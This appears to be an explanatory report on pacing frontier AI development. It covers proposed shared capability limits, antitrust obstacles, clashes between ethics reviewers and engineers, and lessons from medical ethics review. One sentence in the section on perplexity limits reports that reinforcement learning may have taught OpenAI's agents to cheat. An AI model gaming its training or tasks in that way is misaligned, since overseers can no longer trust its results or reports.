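Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about whether a year would be enough. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, and that a complete pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to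 race, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing.

### Shared limits

A shared limit would weaken the rivalry argument, because a company that slowed down would know that its competitors had to do the same. In June 2026, Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for this, loosely modeled on treaties on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The company said that all the leading laboratories would have to take part and prove that they had slowed down. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that Anthropic meant it, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*.

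On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that frontier laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Laboratories would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The limits could loosen as safety techniques improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, and that every frontier laboratory should be willing to promise the same (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

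To set a limit, the laboratories would need a common measure. OpenAI suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each correct next word a probability of one in 20, its perplexity is 20, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. A better model gives the correct words higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower. The limit might forbid companies to go below a certain perplexity until they had shown that their safeguards worked.

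Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing its own figures. Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed them in *Exploring Perplexity and How to Pace the Frontier* as a possible basis for limits if companies also used other measures. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), co-founder Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable. Companies could also game the measure, and would have a reason to rely more on reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its ability to predict text. Reinforcement learning may also have taught OpenAI's agents to cheat, so a badly chosen limit could push companies towards the training that caused trouble in July.

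Even a good measure would not settle who decides whether a company's safeguards are adequate. If each company judges its own, a shared limit amounts to a separate promise from each company. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the summer pauses were "a good first step" but that pacing should be predictable and verifiable across all frontier companies. Outside evaluators with access to every laboratory could verify the pacing, as long as all the companies accepted the same evaluators or at least the same tests.

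### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies' leaders had made such an agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks about safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

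A company that pauses by itself faces much less legal risk, because the subscribers would have to show an agreement and not just similar behaviour. But according to the rivalry argument, such a pause is also the hardest to sustain. Each company would fall behind less in a joint pause, but a joint pause would look more like the agreement that the subscribers allege. Even a weak lawsuit could make executives' lawyers cautious about discussing common limits.

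A government could avoid most of this problem by setting the limit itself, since companies that obey a law are not making a private agreement. Amodei's November proposals would let the government block a dangerous model's training as well as its release. Lifland expects disputes over how officials use this power, but he supports it because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's interests against their own. Such a law would give people outside the companies the authority over training that NIH had over much of biology. In September, however, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", according to Condon.

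## How reviewers and engineers work together and clash

Even a reviewer with the legal power to stop a model depends on the engineers who build it. The engineers know what data they used, can explain a strange test result, and have to make any changes the reviewer demands. The two groups clash mainly because companies give them different deadlines and goals; most engineers have nothing against ethics.

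Most research on these clashes is about the company's own ethics staff, who are not independent because they answer to the same executives as the engineers. But an outside panel has to deal with the same engineers and schedules, usually with less access.

### Launches, targets and reorganisations

In *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) studied people who "own" ethics, the corporate term for being responsible for it across a company. They interviewed 17 people at companies with more than 1,000 employees and drew on their own fieldwork in the industry. They found that many people held three beliefs that shaped ethics work: that talented engineers could judge social harms themselves, that a checklist or software tool could settle an ethical problem for good, and that ethics must not cost the company money. One senior research leader said that people would skip a review that only got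 in their way, because nothing obliged them to take part.

The ethics owners often went along with these beliefs to win their colleagues' support. Metcalf and colleagues warn that a company can then complete an ethics procedure without changing what it builds. They compare this to NASA before the Challenger disaster, when engineers and managers followed risk procedures but gradually came to treat warning signs as normal. NASA had at least defined which outcomes were intolerable, such as loss of life, but the technology companies had not.

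In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) looked more closely at daily work. They interviewed 25 people, mostly current or former ethics staff, and spent about 40 hours at industry talks and seminars. They approached more than 150 people, but many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or legal advice, so the most secretive companies may be missing from the results.

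The ethics staff described most of their colleagues as agreeable. But product managers controlled the time and money, and senior leaders set launch dates partly to beat investors' expectations. A team could agree that a fairness test was a good idea and still skip it to launch on time.

Companies also judged teams by numbers such as revenue or monthly users, which made ethics work hard to justify. One intern's job was to prove that his company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by limiting it. He never saw anyone produce such proof. His team had three bosses in three months, so he could not find out what earlier staff had already tried. Ethics staff had no formal authority and relied on friendships, which reorganisations broke up.

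When a reviewer objects late, the product manager can lose a launch and perhaps a promotion, and the reviewer can lose the goodwill she needs for the next project. If nobody objects, the harm falls mostly on users, who have no part in the decision. One man told Ali and colleagues that he had left a company where he would have had to tell teams to cancel products just before launch, without any protection if they resented it.

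### What had changed by 2026

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. Five of the nine researchers work at Microsoft, so they know the subject well but have a stake in it. The review found that companies had made ethics work more professional. In the earlier studies, engineers often discovered biased results by chance or tested for them only after a public scandal. Since 2023, more companies have had regular tests and specialist jobs, and at a few, documenting a model's behaviour counts towards employees' performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and 2023, and they thought the industry had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

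Priorities have changed much less. More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies give ethics work lower priority than building and releasing products. In studies from 2024 and 2025, staff still complained that they had time for only superficial tests. Small companies found thorough testing even harder. Most of the research consists of interviews, and only two papers report controlled experiments, so it is much better evidence of what staff think about ethics work than of how that work affects products.

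*I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (Nahar, Yang and colleagues, 2025) draws on about 22 hours of observing meetings and working sessions at one organisation in 2023, not only on interviews. The organisation's governance team had prepared templates, training and detailed instructions on responsible AI (RAI), but the data scientists mostly ignored them. One developer said she would use the templates only if she had to. Another team filled them in after finishing the work, to show clients that it had complied, so a reviewer who saw only the completed forms could easily have concluded that the process worked.

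The researchers then tried to make harm feel more relevant by using a language model to write short stories about surprising failures of the kinds of systems practitioners build. In one, maintenance software postpones repairs to a lift because hardly anyone uses it, and the disabled employee who depends on it gets trapped inside. In an experiment with 29 practitioners, those who read such stories spent about ten times as long looking for harms as those who read ordinary ones, and found more kinds of harm. Some engineers' indifference may therefore come from not seeing how ethics applies to their work. The experiment did not test whether the stories led anyone to change a product.

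### What engineers object to

Engineers complain that ethical principles are too vague to build anything from, and the research largely supports them. More than 100 papers in Deng and colleagues' review describe guidance that is too abstract for real projects. Murali Rani, Mohammadi and colleagues also found a lack of practical guidance when they interviewed seven practitioners and surveyed 51 for *An Empirical Study on Decision-Making Aspects in Responsible Software Engineering for AI* (2025). When ethics staff in Ali's interviews recommended fairness tests, engineers asked them whether the model had to score 80 or 85 percent, and often there was no clear answer.

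Engineers need reviewers to specify which measure of fairness they mean, because a program can pass one and fail another. For example, a hypothetical hiring program considers two groups of 100 applicants, with 60 qualified in the first and 30 in the second, and picks exactly the qualified people. It is perfectly fair by a common measure called equal opportunity, because qualified applicants have the same chance in both groups. But it picks the second group at half the rate of the first, so it fails the four-fifths rule, an American guideline that treats a ratio below 80 percent as a sign of discrimination. A reviewer who asks only for "fairness" leaves the engineer to choose between these measures, which is the ethical decision the reviewer was supposed to make.

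Giving engineers fairness measures is not enough. One study in the review found that practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software package without understanding them, then used the ones they picked to defend the model. Reviewers can make this harder by choosing the measure and explaining their choice before anyone sees the results.

Another complaint is that reviewers do not understand the system. Deng and colleagues found that managers and compliance staff often struggled to turn policies into technical instructions and underestimated how much work their requests would take. But engineers can also overestimate what they know. A director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, because the company was well managed and such problems rarely came up. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias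 in its algorithms. He may have understood the software very well without knowing how it affected people.

The most practical complaint is that reviewers give their verdicts after the design is fixed. Ali's interviewees agreed, saying that reviews went well when teams consulted them while still working out an idea, but that teams often came only after training the model.

### One product schedule

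Suppose a company has 24 weeks to build a program that sorts patients' messages to their doctors by urgency. The figures are invented, but the stages are typical.

| Weeks | What the team does | What a reviewer can still change cheaply |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Decides what the program should learn, and from which records | The purpose, the data, the meaning of "urgent", and whether to build it at all |
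| 4–8 | Collects and labels old messages | Which patients the data covers and who labels it |
| 9–14 | Trains the program | The balance between missed emergencies and false alarms |
| 15–20 | Builds it into clinics' software and tests it there | Warnings, and when a nurse must check the ranking |
| 21–24 | Runs final checks and trains clinic staff | Instructions, and how many clinics start first |

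The team plans to treat a message as urgent if clinic staff answered it quickly in the past. But the clinics were slow to answer messages written in poor English, because staff had to find a translator. The program would learn to put those patients at the back of the queue. To prevent this, nurses could read 10,000 old messages and label them by medical urgency. At a minute each, that is about 167 hours of work, or $10,000 at $60 an hour.

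If a reviewer notices the problem in week 2, the nurses can do this during the five weeks already set aside for labelling. The change costs $10,000 and doesn't delay the project.

If she notices it at the end of week 14, the team has to spend five weeks on new labels and another three retraining the program, so the launch is eight weeks late. If the team costs $50,000 a week, the delay costs $410,000, including the nurses' pay.

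At the end of week 23, the team would also need three weeks to repeat the clinic tests, so the delay would be 11 weeks and the bill $560,000. The nurses would do exactly the same work as in week 2, but the correction would cost 56 times as much. (The real difference would be smaller if the team had other useful work to do while it waited.)

A reviewer who first sees the program in week 23 has few good options. She can demand the full 11 weeks, which managers will resist, or two weeks, which would annoy everyone without fixing anything. Or she can let the program launch on condition that a nurse reads every message it ranks as low priority. That would protect patients, but it would remove much of the reason for buying the program.

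A review in week 2 cannot find everything, because there is no program to test yet. Some ranking errors will appear only after training, and only the clinic tests can show whether receptionists start to ignore low-ranked messages. The company should therefore hold short reviews in weeks 2, 14 and 20. Reviewers should promise to answer within a few days and not to reopen a settled question without new evidence. In return, the engineers should tell them whenever the plan changes.

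Some companies already do part of this. A few of Ali's interviewees described compulsory assessments at the start of a project, after which sensitive products went to a committee for approval. They mostly liked the system. Engineers also need time for such work. At the company described in *Engaged AI Governance* (2026), eight employees attended a governance workshop during paid hours, and management supported the changes that followed.

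### What reviewers object to

Reviewers complain that teams hide things from them or come to them only days before a launch. This can happen without bad faith. Ali and colleagues asked ten product managers at large technology companies about ethics teams. Six replied, and only one had heard of such a team at their own company. In health care, privacy rules often stop developers from sharing data with the doctors who could check it. An outside reviewer can solve some of these problems by agreeing on confidentiality and access before the project begins.

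Retaliation is harder to deal with. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that whistleblowing harmed people's careers in 43 to 57 percent of cases. The cases came from lists of notable whistleblowers in several industries, so the risk is probably lower for someone who raises a concern in a meeting. OpenAI's safety framework lets any employee report a suspected violation, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises it for not guaranteeing anonymity or protection from retaliation. A separate company policy can provide both, but employees need to know about it before they speak up.

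The best-known dispute of this kind began at Google in 2020. Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, had written a paper with colleagues inside and outside Google on the dangers of large language models. They warned about the models' energy use, the prejudices in their training data, and readers' tendency to mistake fluent text for understanding. In November, Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names.

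Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI division, told staff the team had submitted the paper for internal review only a day before its deadline, although reviewers needed two weeks. He also said the paper ignored recent research on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru objected that managers had not told her who had criticised the paper or given her a proper chance to respond. Her supporters said that Google often approved papers at short notice, and that its reviewers normally checked for confidential information, not missing citations.

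Gebru and Google also disagree about how she left. Gebru set conditions for removing the names and said that if Google could not meet them, she would arrange a date to leave. Google replied that it was accepting her resignation, effective immediately, and criticised an email in which she had told colleagues that the company's diversity efforts were pointless. Gebru says she did not resign and that Google fired her.

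The usual roles were reversed in this dispute. Google, as the reviewer, complained that the work had arrived too late. Gebru complained, as engineers often do, that the verdict came without reasons she could use. Both complaints may have been justified. But an author can add a missing reference, so its absence does not explain why Google wanted the whole paper withdrawn. Google was also building the kind of model the paper criticised, so it had an interest in the outcome that an independent reviewer would not have had. The paper passed the conference's own review and was published in March 2021.

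In February 2021 Google put a different executive in charge of its work on responsible AI and fired Mitchell, saying she had moved confidential files out of the company. She had reportedly been searching her messages for evidence of how Google had treated Gebru. The new manager is weak evidence of punishment, because technology companies often reorganise. But the dispute probably discouraged other critics, whatever Google intended, and many of Ali's interviewees mentioned Gebru when they explained the risks of their work.

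### When engineers refuse

Engineers can also stop a project themselves. For *It's about power* (2023), Widder, Zhen and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21 of them. The most common concerns were military uses, privacy, advertising and surveillance. The participants were volunteers, so the study cannot show how common such concerns are among engineers generally, but it describes in detail what the participants did about them.

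Engineers found it easiest to get a bug fixed, because the company usually wanted that too. One engineer reported a possible error in a safety simulation for lifting cranes, and an investigation quickly found the cause. When the same engineer warned that rounding off map coordinates could wrongly deny people insurance, the client told him she did not care. His manager threatened to fire him, and he quit. Objecting to a whole product or to the company's business was harder still.

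Some engineers succeeded by appealing to the company's interests. One worried that face identification software would help with surveillance. He told his managers that the team was too small to build it and persuaded them to build a tool that only checks whether two pictures show the same person. Another refused to install a rushed update to hospital software and dared his manager to fire him, and the managers reconsidered.

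Resignation worked only when the engineer was hard to replace. One man thought his project would collapse without him, while another learned that the company had hired someone else. Engineers with savings could take the risk more easily than those with families to support or visas that depended on their jobs.

Most engineers probably would not refuse work on ethical grounds. Miklian and Hoelscher's *A New Digital Divide?* (2025) surveyed 421 developers in the San Francisco Bay Area, and 81 percent said that their chief executive's personal beliefs influenced their company's products a fair amount or a great deal. In the same survey, 74 percent said they would build a feature that restricted certain human freedoms, according to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026). A company can usually replace the few who object, unless they act together.

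Google employees protested in 2018 against Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to analyse drone footage. More than 3,000 signed a letter asking the company to cancel its contract, and about a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract when it ended the next year. Days later it published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Internal emails obtained by journalists showed that Google had expected the work to grow, so the protest probably changed the company's plans.

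The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies after the protest, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons. But the campaign still inspires other technology workers, according to *The Future of Tech Labor* (2025). One person interviewed for that study had labelled data that may have helped train weapons, and complained that nobody had asked for permission. Google's engineers had much more influence than this worker because Google could not easily replace thousands of them at once.

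Staff do not always use that influence to promote caution. Google's staff also helped force the company to close its ethics council in 2019, and OpenAI's staff forced the return of the chief executive the board had dismissed in 2023.

In February 2026, more than 200 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter supporting their rival Anthropic's refusal to let its technology be used for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). The Pentagon was negotiating with both companies at the time. The signatories wrote that officials were trying to divide the companies, and that this "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. If engineers at every company refused the same work, no company could win the contract just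 by being less scrupulous, but 200 people are far too few to make a threat to refuse credible.

Many more people signed the July 2026 petition, *Pacing the Frontier*, but they demanded less of their employers. It had 1,134 signatures on the day it came out, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). The signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and several smaller companies. They wanted the US government's help but did not ask their own companies to stop anything.

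Executives signed the petition too, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped with the wording, according to Axios, so this was not a revolt like the one over Maven. A company gives up little by supporting limits that do not yet exist and would also bind its rivals. The petition may still help reviewers, because a board that wants to delay a model has to worry about how the company's staff will react, and more than a thousand people in the industry have now said publicly that they want a way to slow down. Before relying on that support, a board should ask its own engineers whether they would accept a delay even if rival companies carried on.

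## What ethics review has cost and prevented in medicine

Reviewers and engineers who argue over a delay rarely know what problems it will cause or prevent. Medicine has the longest record of compulsory ethics review, so it is the best place to look for evidence. Critics have measured the hours review takes and estimated the deaths it causes, but nobody has reliably counted the deaths it prevents.

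### The heart-attack trial

In 2011, Simon Whitney, a physician, and Carl Schneider, a law professor, published the best-known estimate of deaths attributed to ethics review. They studied ISIS-2, a trial of aspirin and a clot-dissolving drug that recruited about 17,200 heart attack patients in 16 countries between 1985 and 1987. Together, the drugs reduced deaths from heart and blood-vessel disease over the next five weeks by 42 percent.

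In one trial, British doctors could get consent just by mentioning that the patient would be taking part in research, while American patients had to sign a 1,750-word form. Britain recruited about 6,000 patients and the United States 400. If American hospitals had recruited 177 patients a month, as Britain's did, instead of 12, the trial would have finished about eight months sooner.

Whitney and Schneider used four figures to work out how many Americans would have survived if doctors had learned the result eight months earlier.

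| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible patients a month | 19,633 | 760,000 American heart-attack patients in 1987, of whom 31 percent were eligible, divided by 12 |
| Deaths avoided by treatment | 5.6 per 100 patients | The trial's results |
| Delay | 8 months | The gap between American and British recruitment |
| Extra patients who got the treatment | 75 percent | Use rose from under 1 percent before the trial to 76 percent in 1998 |

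Multiplying them gives 19,633 × 0.056 × 8 × 0.75, or about 6,600 deaths. The published figure is 6,538, probably because the death rate in the table is rounded. If the United States had matched Britain's recruitment per head, the trial would have finished 20 months sooner. Using that delay instead of 8 months would make the estimate two and a half times as large.

The weakest assumption is that ethics regulation caused the eight-month delay. It came from the rules on consent, not from waiting for a committee. Hunter (2015), in *Is research ethics regulation really killing people?*, objects that researchers ought to obtain proper consent whether or not a regulator makes them. The American form may have been far too long for someone having a heart attack, but a shorter one would still have taken some time. Whitney and Schneider admit they cannot prove how much of the gap in recruitment the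 form caused.

Hunter repeated the calculation with the average time that studies spent in ethics review in New South Wales in 2012, which was 77 days. The committees had the application for 45 of those days and the researchers for 32. The estimate fell to 2,087 deaths. That is still a large number for one trial, but ISIS-2 was exceptional because it found a very effective treatment for a very common illness. Delaying a trial of a useless drug causes no deaths. Whitney and Schneider acknowledge this and did not claim to have weighed the harms of review against its benefits.

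Hunter also argues that researchers work on other projects while they wait, so review hardly reduces total research. He is probably right, but each result still arrives later. In 2007, Christie and colleagues made a rough estimate of how many cancer deaths this delay causes in Australia. About 36,000 Australians died of cancer each year, and survival was improving by about 1 percent a year, or 360 lives. If ethics review holds up every advance by two months, a sixth of a year, about 60 more people die each year. But this assumes all the improvement came from research that had to wait for an Australian committee, when much of it surely came from better care and from trials in other countries.

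### One study and 43 verdicts

The staff time that ethics review takes is easier to establish. In 2006 Lee Green, a family doctor, and his colleagues described seeking approval to run the same study at 43 clinics for American veterans. They only wanted to observe how the clinics worked, and had designed the study to qualify for the faster review allowed for low-risk research.

One site exempted the study from review, although it did not qualify for exemption. Ten gave it the faster review, 31 required full review, and one rejected it as too risky. Approval took 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286. The team spent about 4,680 hours on the process over 19 months, more than two years' work for one full-time employee. Most revisions concerned the wording of the consent form, but two sites insisted on changes that increased the risk to participants.

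When boards disagree, either the stricter or the more lenient one may be right. Hunter gives the example of an international study that ran into trouble only with a committee in New Zealand, which may have been overzealous or may have been the only one to notice a real risk. But the boards at the veterans' clinics were judging an identical, low-risk plan under the same federal rules, so most of the differences probably came from the boards rather than the study. An investigator in that position learns to write for the strictest board, whether or not its demands protect anyone.

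### The hospital checklist

Peter Pronovost, a doctor at Johns Hopkins University, led a project to prevent infections from catheters, the tubes inserted into patients' large veins. Staff in 103 intensive care units in Michigan followed a five-step checklist, and infections fell by as much as 66 percent. The project had no control group, so other improvements may have contributed. Foubister, writing for the Commonwealth Fund, reports that Pronovost submitted the plan to the Hopkins review board before starting. The board classified it as exempt.

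Pronovost's team published the results in December 2006. A single complaint then set off a federal investigation, according to *Here's how the Johns Hopkins and OHRP controversy unfolded* (2008). The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), which enforces the Common Rule at HHS, decided in July 2007 that the project was not exempt from the rule. In a letter to the university that November, OHRP (2007) repeated that Hopkins should have obtained a review board's approval and the consent of the patients and the staff who treated them. By then Hopkins had told Pronovost to suspend the project.

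The surgeon Atul Gawande called the government's decision "bizarre and dangerous" in The New York Times (quoted in Relias Media's *Quest for excellence hits ethical impasse; landmark prevention program shut down*). The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) replied in January 2008 that a board had to review the study first because its purpose was to find out whether the checklist reduced infections, which nobody had yet proved (Relias Media's *OHRP action shuts down quality improvement research in Michigan*).

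A month later OHRP closed the case. The Michigan hospitals were now using the checklist as ordinary care and sending Hopkins only data without patients' identities, so they were no longer doing research on human subjects. OHRP (2008) added that the original project would probably have qualified for the faster review and a waiver of consent. It also noted that federal funding for the project had ended in September 2005, almost two years before its first ruling.

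The harm was probably smaller than the headlines suggested. Hospitals in Michigan apparently kept using the checklist, and only the data collection stopped. Gawande wrote that Hopkins also had to halt plans to extend the programme to other states, which may have led to deaths. It is unclear how long hospitals in those states waited or what they did in the meantime.

The case is better evidence that the rule was badly placed than that it caused deaths. A hospital could have introduced the same checklist without review if it had not tried to learn whether the checklist worked. Its patients would have faced the same risks, and probably nobody would have noticed if the checklist failed.

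### What review may have prevented

Compulsory review followed abuses, of which the Tuskegee syphilis study is the most notorious. In 1963 doctors at a Brooklyn hospital injected live cancer cells into elderly patients without telling them what the injections contained. Three years later Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, published a list of 22 studies in which researchers had endangered patients, often without their knowledge. Many came from leading universities. Abuses this flagrant now seem rare in American research, and a board would almost certainly refuse a plan to withhold penicillin from people with syphilis, as the Tuskegee researchers did.

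Ethics review does not account for all of the decline in abuse, because other changes in the same period would have reduced abuse even without review boards. A 1962 law required consent for most tests of experimental drugs. Patients sued, journals began to ask authors about ethical approval, and medical schools taught students that they needed a patient's permission.

Tuskegee itself is a reason not to give review too much credit. In 1969 a panel of doctors convened by the CDC recommended continuing the study. Three years later, after the press exposed the study, another panel advised ending it. The facts had hardly changed, but the second panel met in public view and included people from outside medicine. Reviewers who share the researchers' assumptions may approve research that outsiders find appalling.

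A review board can refuse a bad study before the first patient enrols, whereas a court or a journal usually learns of one after someone has suffered. Review therefore probably made the new norms more reliable, although it did not create them. The direct evidence is modest. Hunter cites a study of committees' letters to researchers, which found that most of the harms the committees asked researchers to avoid were relatively minor.

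In 2009 GAO reported that its undercover investigators had invented a medical device and sent a plan to test it on people to three independent boards. Two boards did not approve the plan. The third did, which shows that a board could fail to recognise a dangerous or absurd study. After the investigators revealed the deception, that board agreed to take on no new studies of FDA-regulated products, and it later closed.

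### Deaths in approved trials

Boards have also approved studies that killed people. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Federal investigators found that the researchers had not promptly reported serious reactions in earlier volunteers. The consent form also omitted the deaths of monkeys given a similar treatment. A board that relies on researchers to report hazards will miss the ones they leave out.

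In 2001 Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old, died after inhaling hexamethonium in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins. The researcher had searched the medical literature but missed reports from the 1950s that linked the chemical to lung damage, and the ethics board did not find them either. Those reports were available in a good library, so Roche's death is a clearer failure of review than Gelsinger's.

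*Predicting Harms and Benefits in Translational Trials* argues that such failures occur because researchers, sponsors and oversight bodies often predict risks from too narrow a range of evidence. In one trial it cites, patients given the drug developed dementia earlier and had more skin cancer than those given a placebo. Lack of time makes this worse. Federal inspectors concluded that boards had to "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise", according to *A Central Institutional Review Board for Multi-Institutional Trials* (2002).

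A few deaths are enough to show that a slow review is not necessarily thorough, since a board can spend months on the wording of a consent form and never read the toxicology data. The deaths do not show how often boards miss hazards, because nobody knows how many dangerous studies boards have stopped or made safer.

### Attempts to measure the boards

GAO found in 2023 that federal agencies had never assessed whether boards protect people, though HHS's own inspector general had already recommended work on performance measures in 1998. GAO gave several reasons for the lack of progress: researchers had no validated measure of protection, they could not easily separate a board's contribution from that of the sponsor, the hospital or the investigator, and little money was available for such studies.

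Academic research on ethics review has concentrated on what is easy to count. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* examined 198 papers. About 74 percent assessed administrative processes, and only seven studied research participants.

GAO recommended that HHS and FDA examine ways to measure the effectiveness of ethics review boards and adopt them as appropriate. Officials held public meetings in 2023 and 2024, where experts discussed the options. GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented, although HHS had not adopted any new measure. FDA did learn that independent boards, which review about half of the clinical research it regulates, made up less than 5 percent of the boards it chose to inspect. It now plans to inspect each independent board at least once every five years.

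Reformers have made more progress on reducing duplicate reviews. Since 2018, NIH has required a single board for most of the multi-site studies it funds, and since 2020 the Common Rule has required one for most federally funded multi-site research. FDA's *Institutional Review Boards; Cooperative Research* (2022) proposed a similar rule for the trials FDA regulates. In July 2026, the law firm Ropes & Gray's *HHS Operation TrialBlazer* (2026) still listed the FDA rule only as a potential rule.

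Having a single board review a study for all its sites has not always saved time. Green, Goodman and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of single IRB review for multisite human subjects research*, report on a workshop of 77 people, most of whom run or oversee such reviews. Participants said that most institutions still required their own application, and that some practically repeated the whole review. Local boards typically approve low-risk studies within two weeks, so arranging for a single board can take more work than it saves. The participants wanted a rigorous study of when the policy helps.

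A network of stroke trials has had better results. Its central board at the University of Cincinnati has overseen 13 main trials since 2014. Linke, Braggs-Brown and colleagues (2026) report in *Ten years of Central IRB review for an NIH-funded large clinical trial* that the first 161 hospitals took a median of 27 days to sign the agreement to rely on the board, but that renewals took more than 100 days on average. Several of these researchers work at the university, so this is partly the board's own account. If a single board misses a hazard, patients at every site face it. Using 43 boards wasted a great deal of time, but each board was another chance that someone would know about a problem.

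In June 2026 HHS began Operation TrialBlazer, a campaign to bring early drug trials back to the United States. *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, reports that an FDA commissioner had said companies needed about 380 days to get permission for a first trial in the United States and 220 in China. These figures measure the wait for a drug regulator more than for an ethics board. Members of Congress often cite Australia as a faster model. Australia saves time by relying more on ethics review, since an ethics committee reviews most early trials there and the national regulator only receives a notice.

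### Who gets the blame

After Roche died, newspapers printed her name, and OHRP suspended nearly all federally funded research on people at Johns Hopkins for several days. Whitney and Schneider estimate that patients died because consent requirements delayed ISIS-2, but nobody could have identified those patients. Their families had no reason to suspect that consent forms at other hospitals had contributed to the deaths.

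This difference gives a board member a reason to be too cautious. She may face investigators and reporters if she approves a study that kills someone. If she asks for a third revision, the researcher is annoyed and a future patient may die because of the delay, but nobody will connect that death with her. The officials who supervise her have the same incentive, which may help explain why OHRP took such a strict view of the checklist six years after Roche's death at the same university.

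Whitney developed this argument in a later book. A review of the book on the blog Astral Codex Ten says that board members are caught between lawyers, regulators, politicians and the press, and that the stricter system in place since the 1990s probably prevents fewer than ten deaths a decade and causes tens of thousands. The account of the pressures on board members is more convincing than the death figures, because the estimate of deaths caused depends on guesses about what delayed or abandoned studies would have found, and nobody has measured the deaths prevented.

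In a 2011 talk, Ian Roberts, a trial researcher in London, used the word "ethicide" for rules so restrictive that they keep patients from getting beneficial treatments in time. He argued that an ethics committee should consider the harm of withholding a treatment as well as the harm of giving it (Center for Global Development, 2011). Researchers made the same point about CRASH-2, a trial of a drug for badly injured patients who were bleeding. They calculated that about one sixth of the patients missed the chance to benefit because staff spent time on consent (LSHTM, *Red tape for clinical trial consent can be lethal, experts say*).

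The asymmetry does not prove that boards are too strict overall, because boards also face financial pressure to approve studies. A university wants the grants its researchers bring in, and a commercial board earns fees from the people whose studies it reviews. GAO noted policymakers' concern that some independent boards might put profit first. These pressures may be stronger than the fear of blame at some boards.

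### What carries over to AI developers

AI companies can avoid medicine's worst omission by measuring their reviewers' performance from the start. An outsider could write a few fictitious project plans with serious hidden faults, as the GAO did with its invented device, and mix them with real ones. If reviewers caught only two faults in ten, the company would learn more from that result than from years of approval rates. Reviewers should also record how many days each project waited for them and what they changed, so that people can weigh the delay against the changes.

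The checklist case suggests that whether a project needs review should depend on its risk, not on whether it is labeled "research". If a developer must seek approval to study a change to its chatbot but not to make the change, it has a reason to skip the study. The case of the veterans' clinics suggests that regulators should accept one another's tests when those tests measure the same things, especially as more American states pass their own AI laws. Regulators should still let a second tester examine the most dangerous models, in case the first misses something.

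The deaths of Roche and Gelsinger are also directly relevant to AI review. Reviewers need the time and skill to look for evidence themselves, and developers should have to tell them about earlier accidents. A carefully worded form can't replace either safeguard.

A reviewer who answers to managers at an AI company may be blamed more for delaying a product than for approving a harmful one, because the managers see a missed launch date at once and may never hear of the harm a product does. A hospital's ethics board faces the opposite pressure. A government official with a public veto would be in a position more like the hospital board's, because the public would hear about a disaster after approval but wouldn't know what benefits a blocked model would have brought.

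Other lessons depend on having identifiable subjects. A trial has a list of volunteers, who can give consent, report side effects and leave. The people whom an AI model harms may never have used it, so consent cannot protect them as it protected patients after Tuskegee. Whitney and Schneider estimated the harm from delaying ISIS-2 using a count of eligible patients and a death rate from a controlled trial. Researchers have no equivalent figures for an AI model, so they cannot easily estimate the harm from delaying one.

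Public funding matters even more. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP) could halt research across Johns Hopkins in 2001 because the university needed federal grants, but a privately funded developer has no grant for OHRP to suspend. The FDA is a better model for AI because its rules apply regardless of who funds the research.

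## Weighing a delay against the harm it may prevent

Regulators who could hold back any AI product, as the FDA can hold back a drug, would need a way to judge when a delay is worthwhile. During a delay, people go without the product's benefits. A review is justified if it reduces the chance of serious harm enough to outweigh that loss. Few people on either side would dispute this, but they disagree about how large the lost benefits and the reduction in risk are, and about what to do when nobody knows.

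### The case against delay

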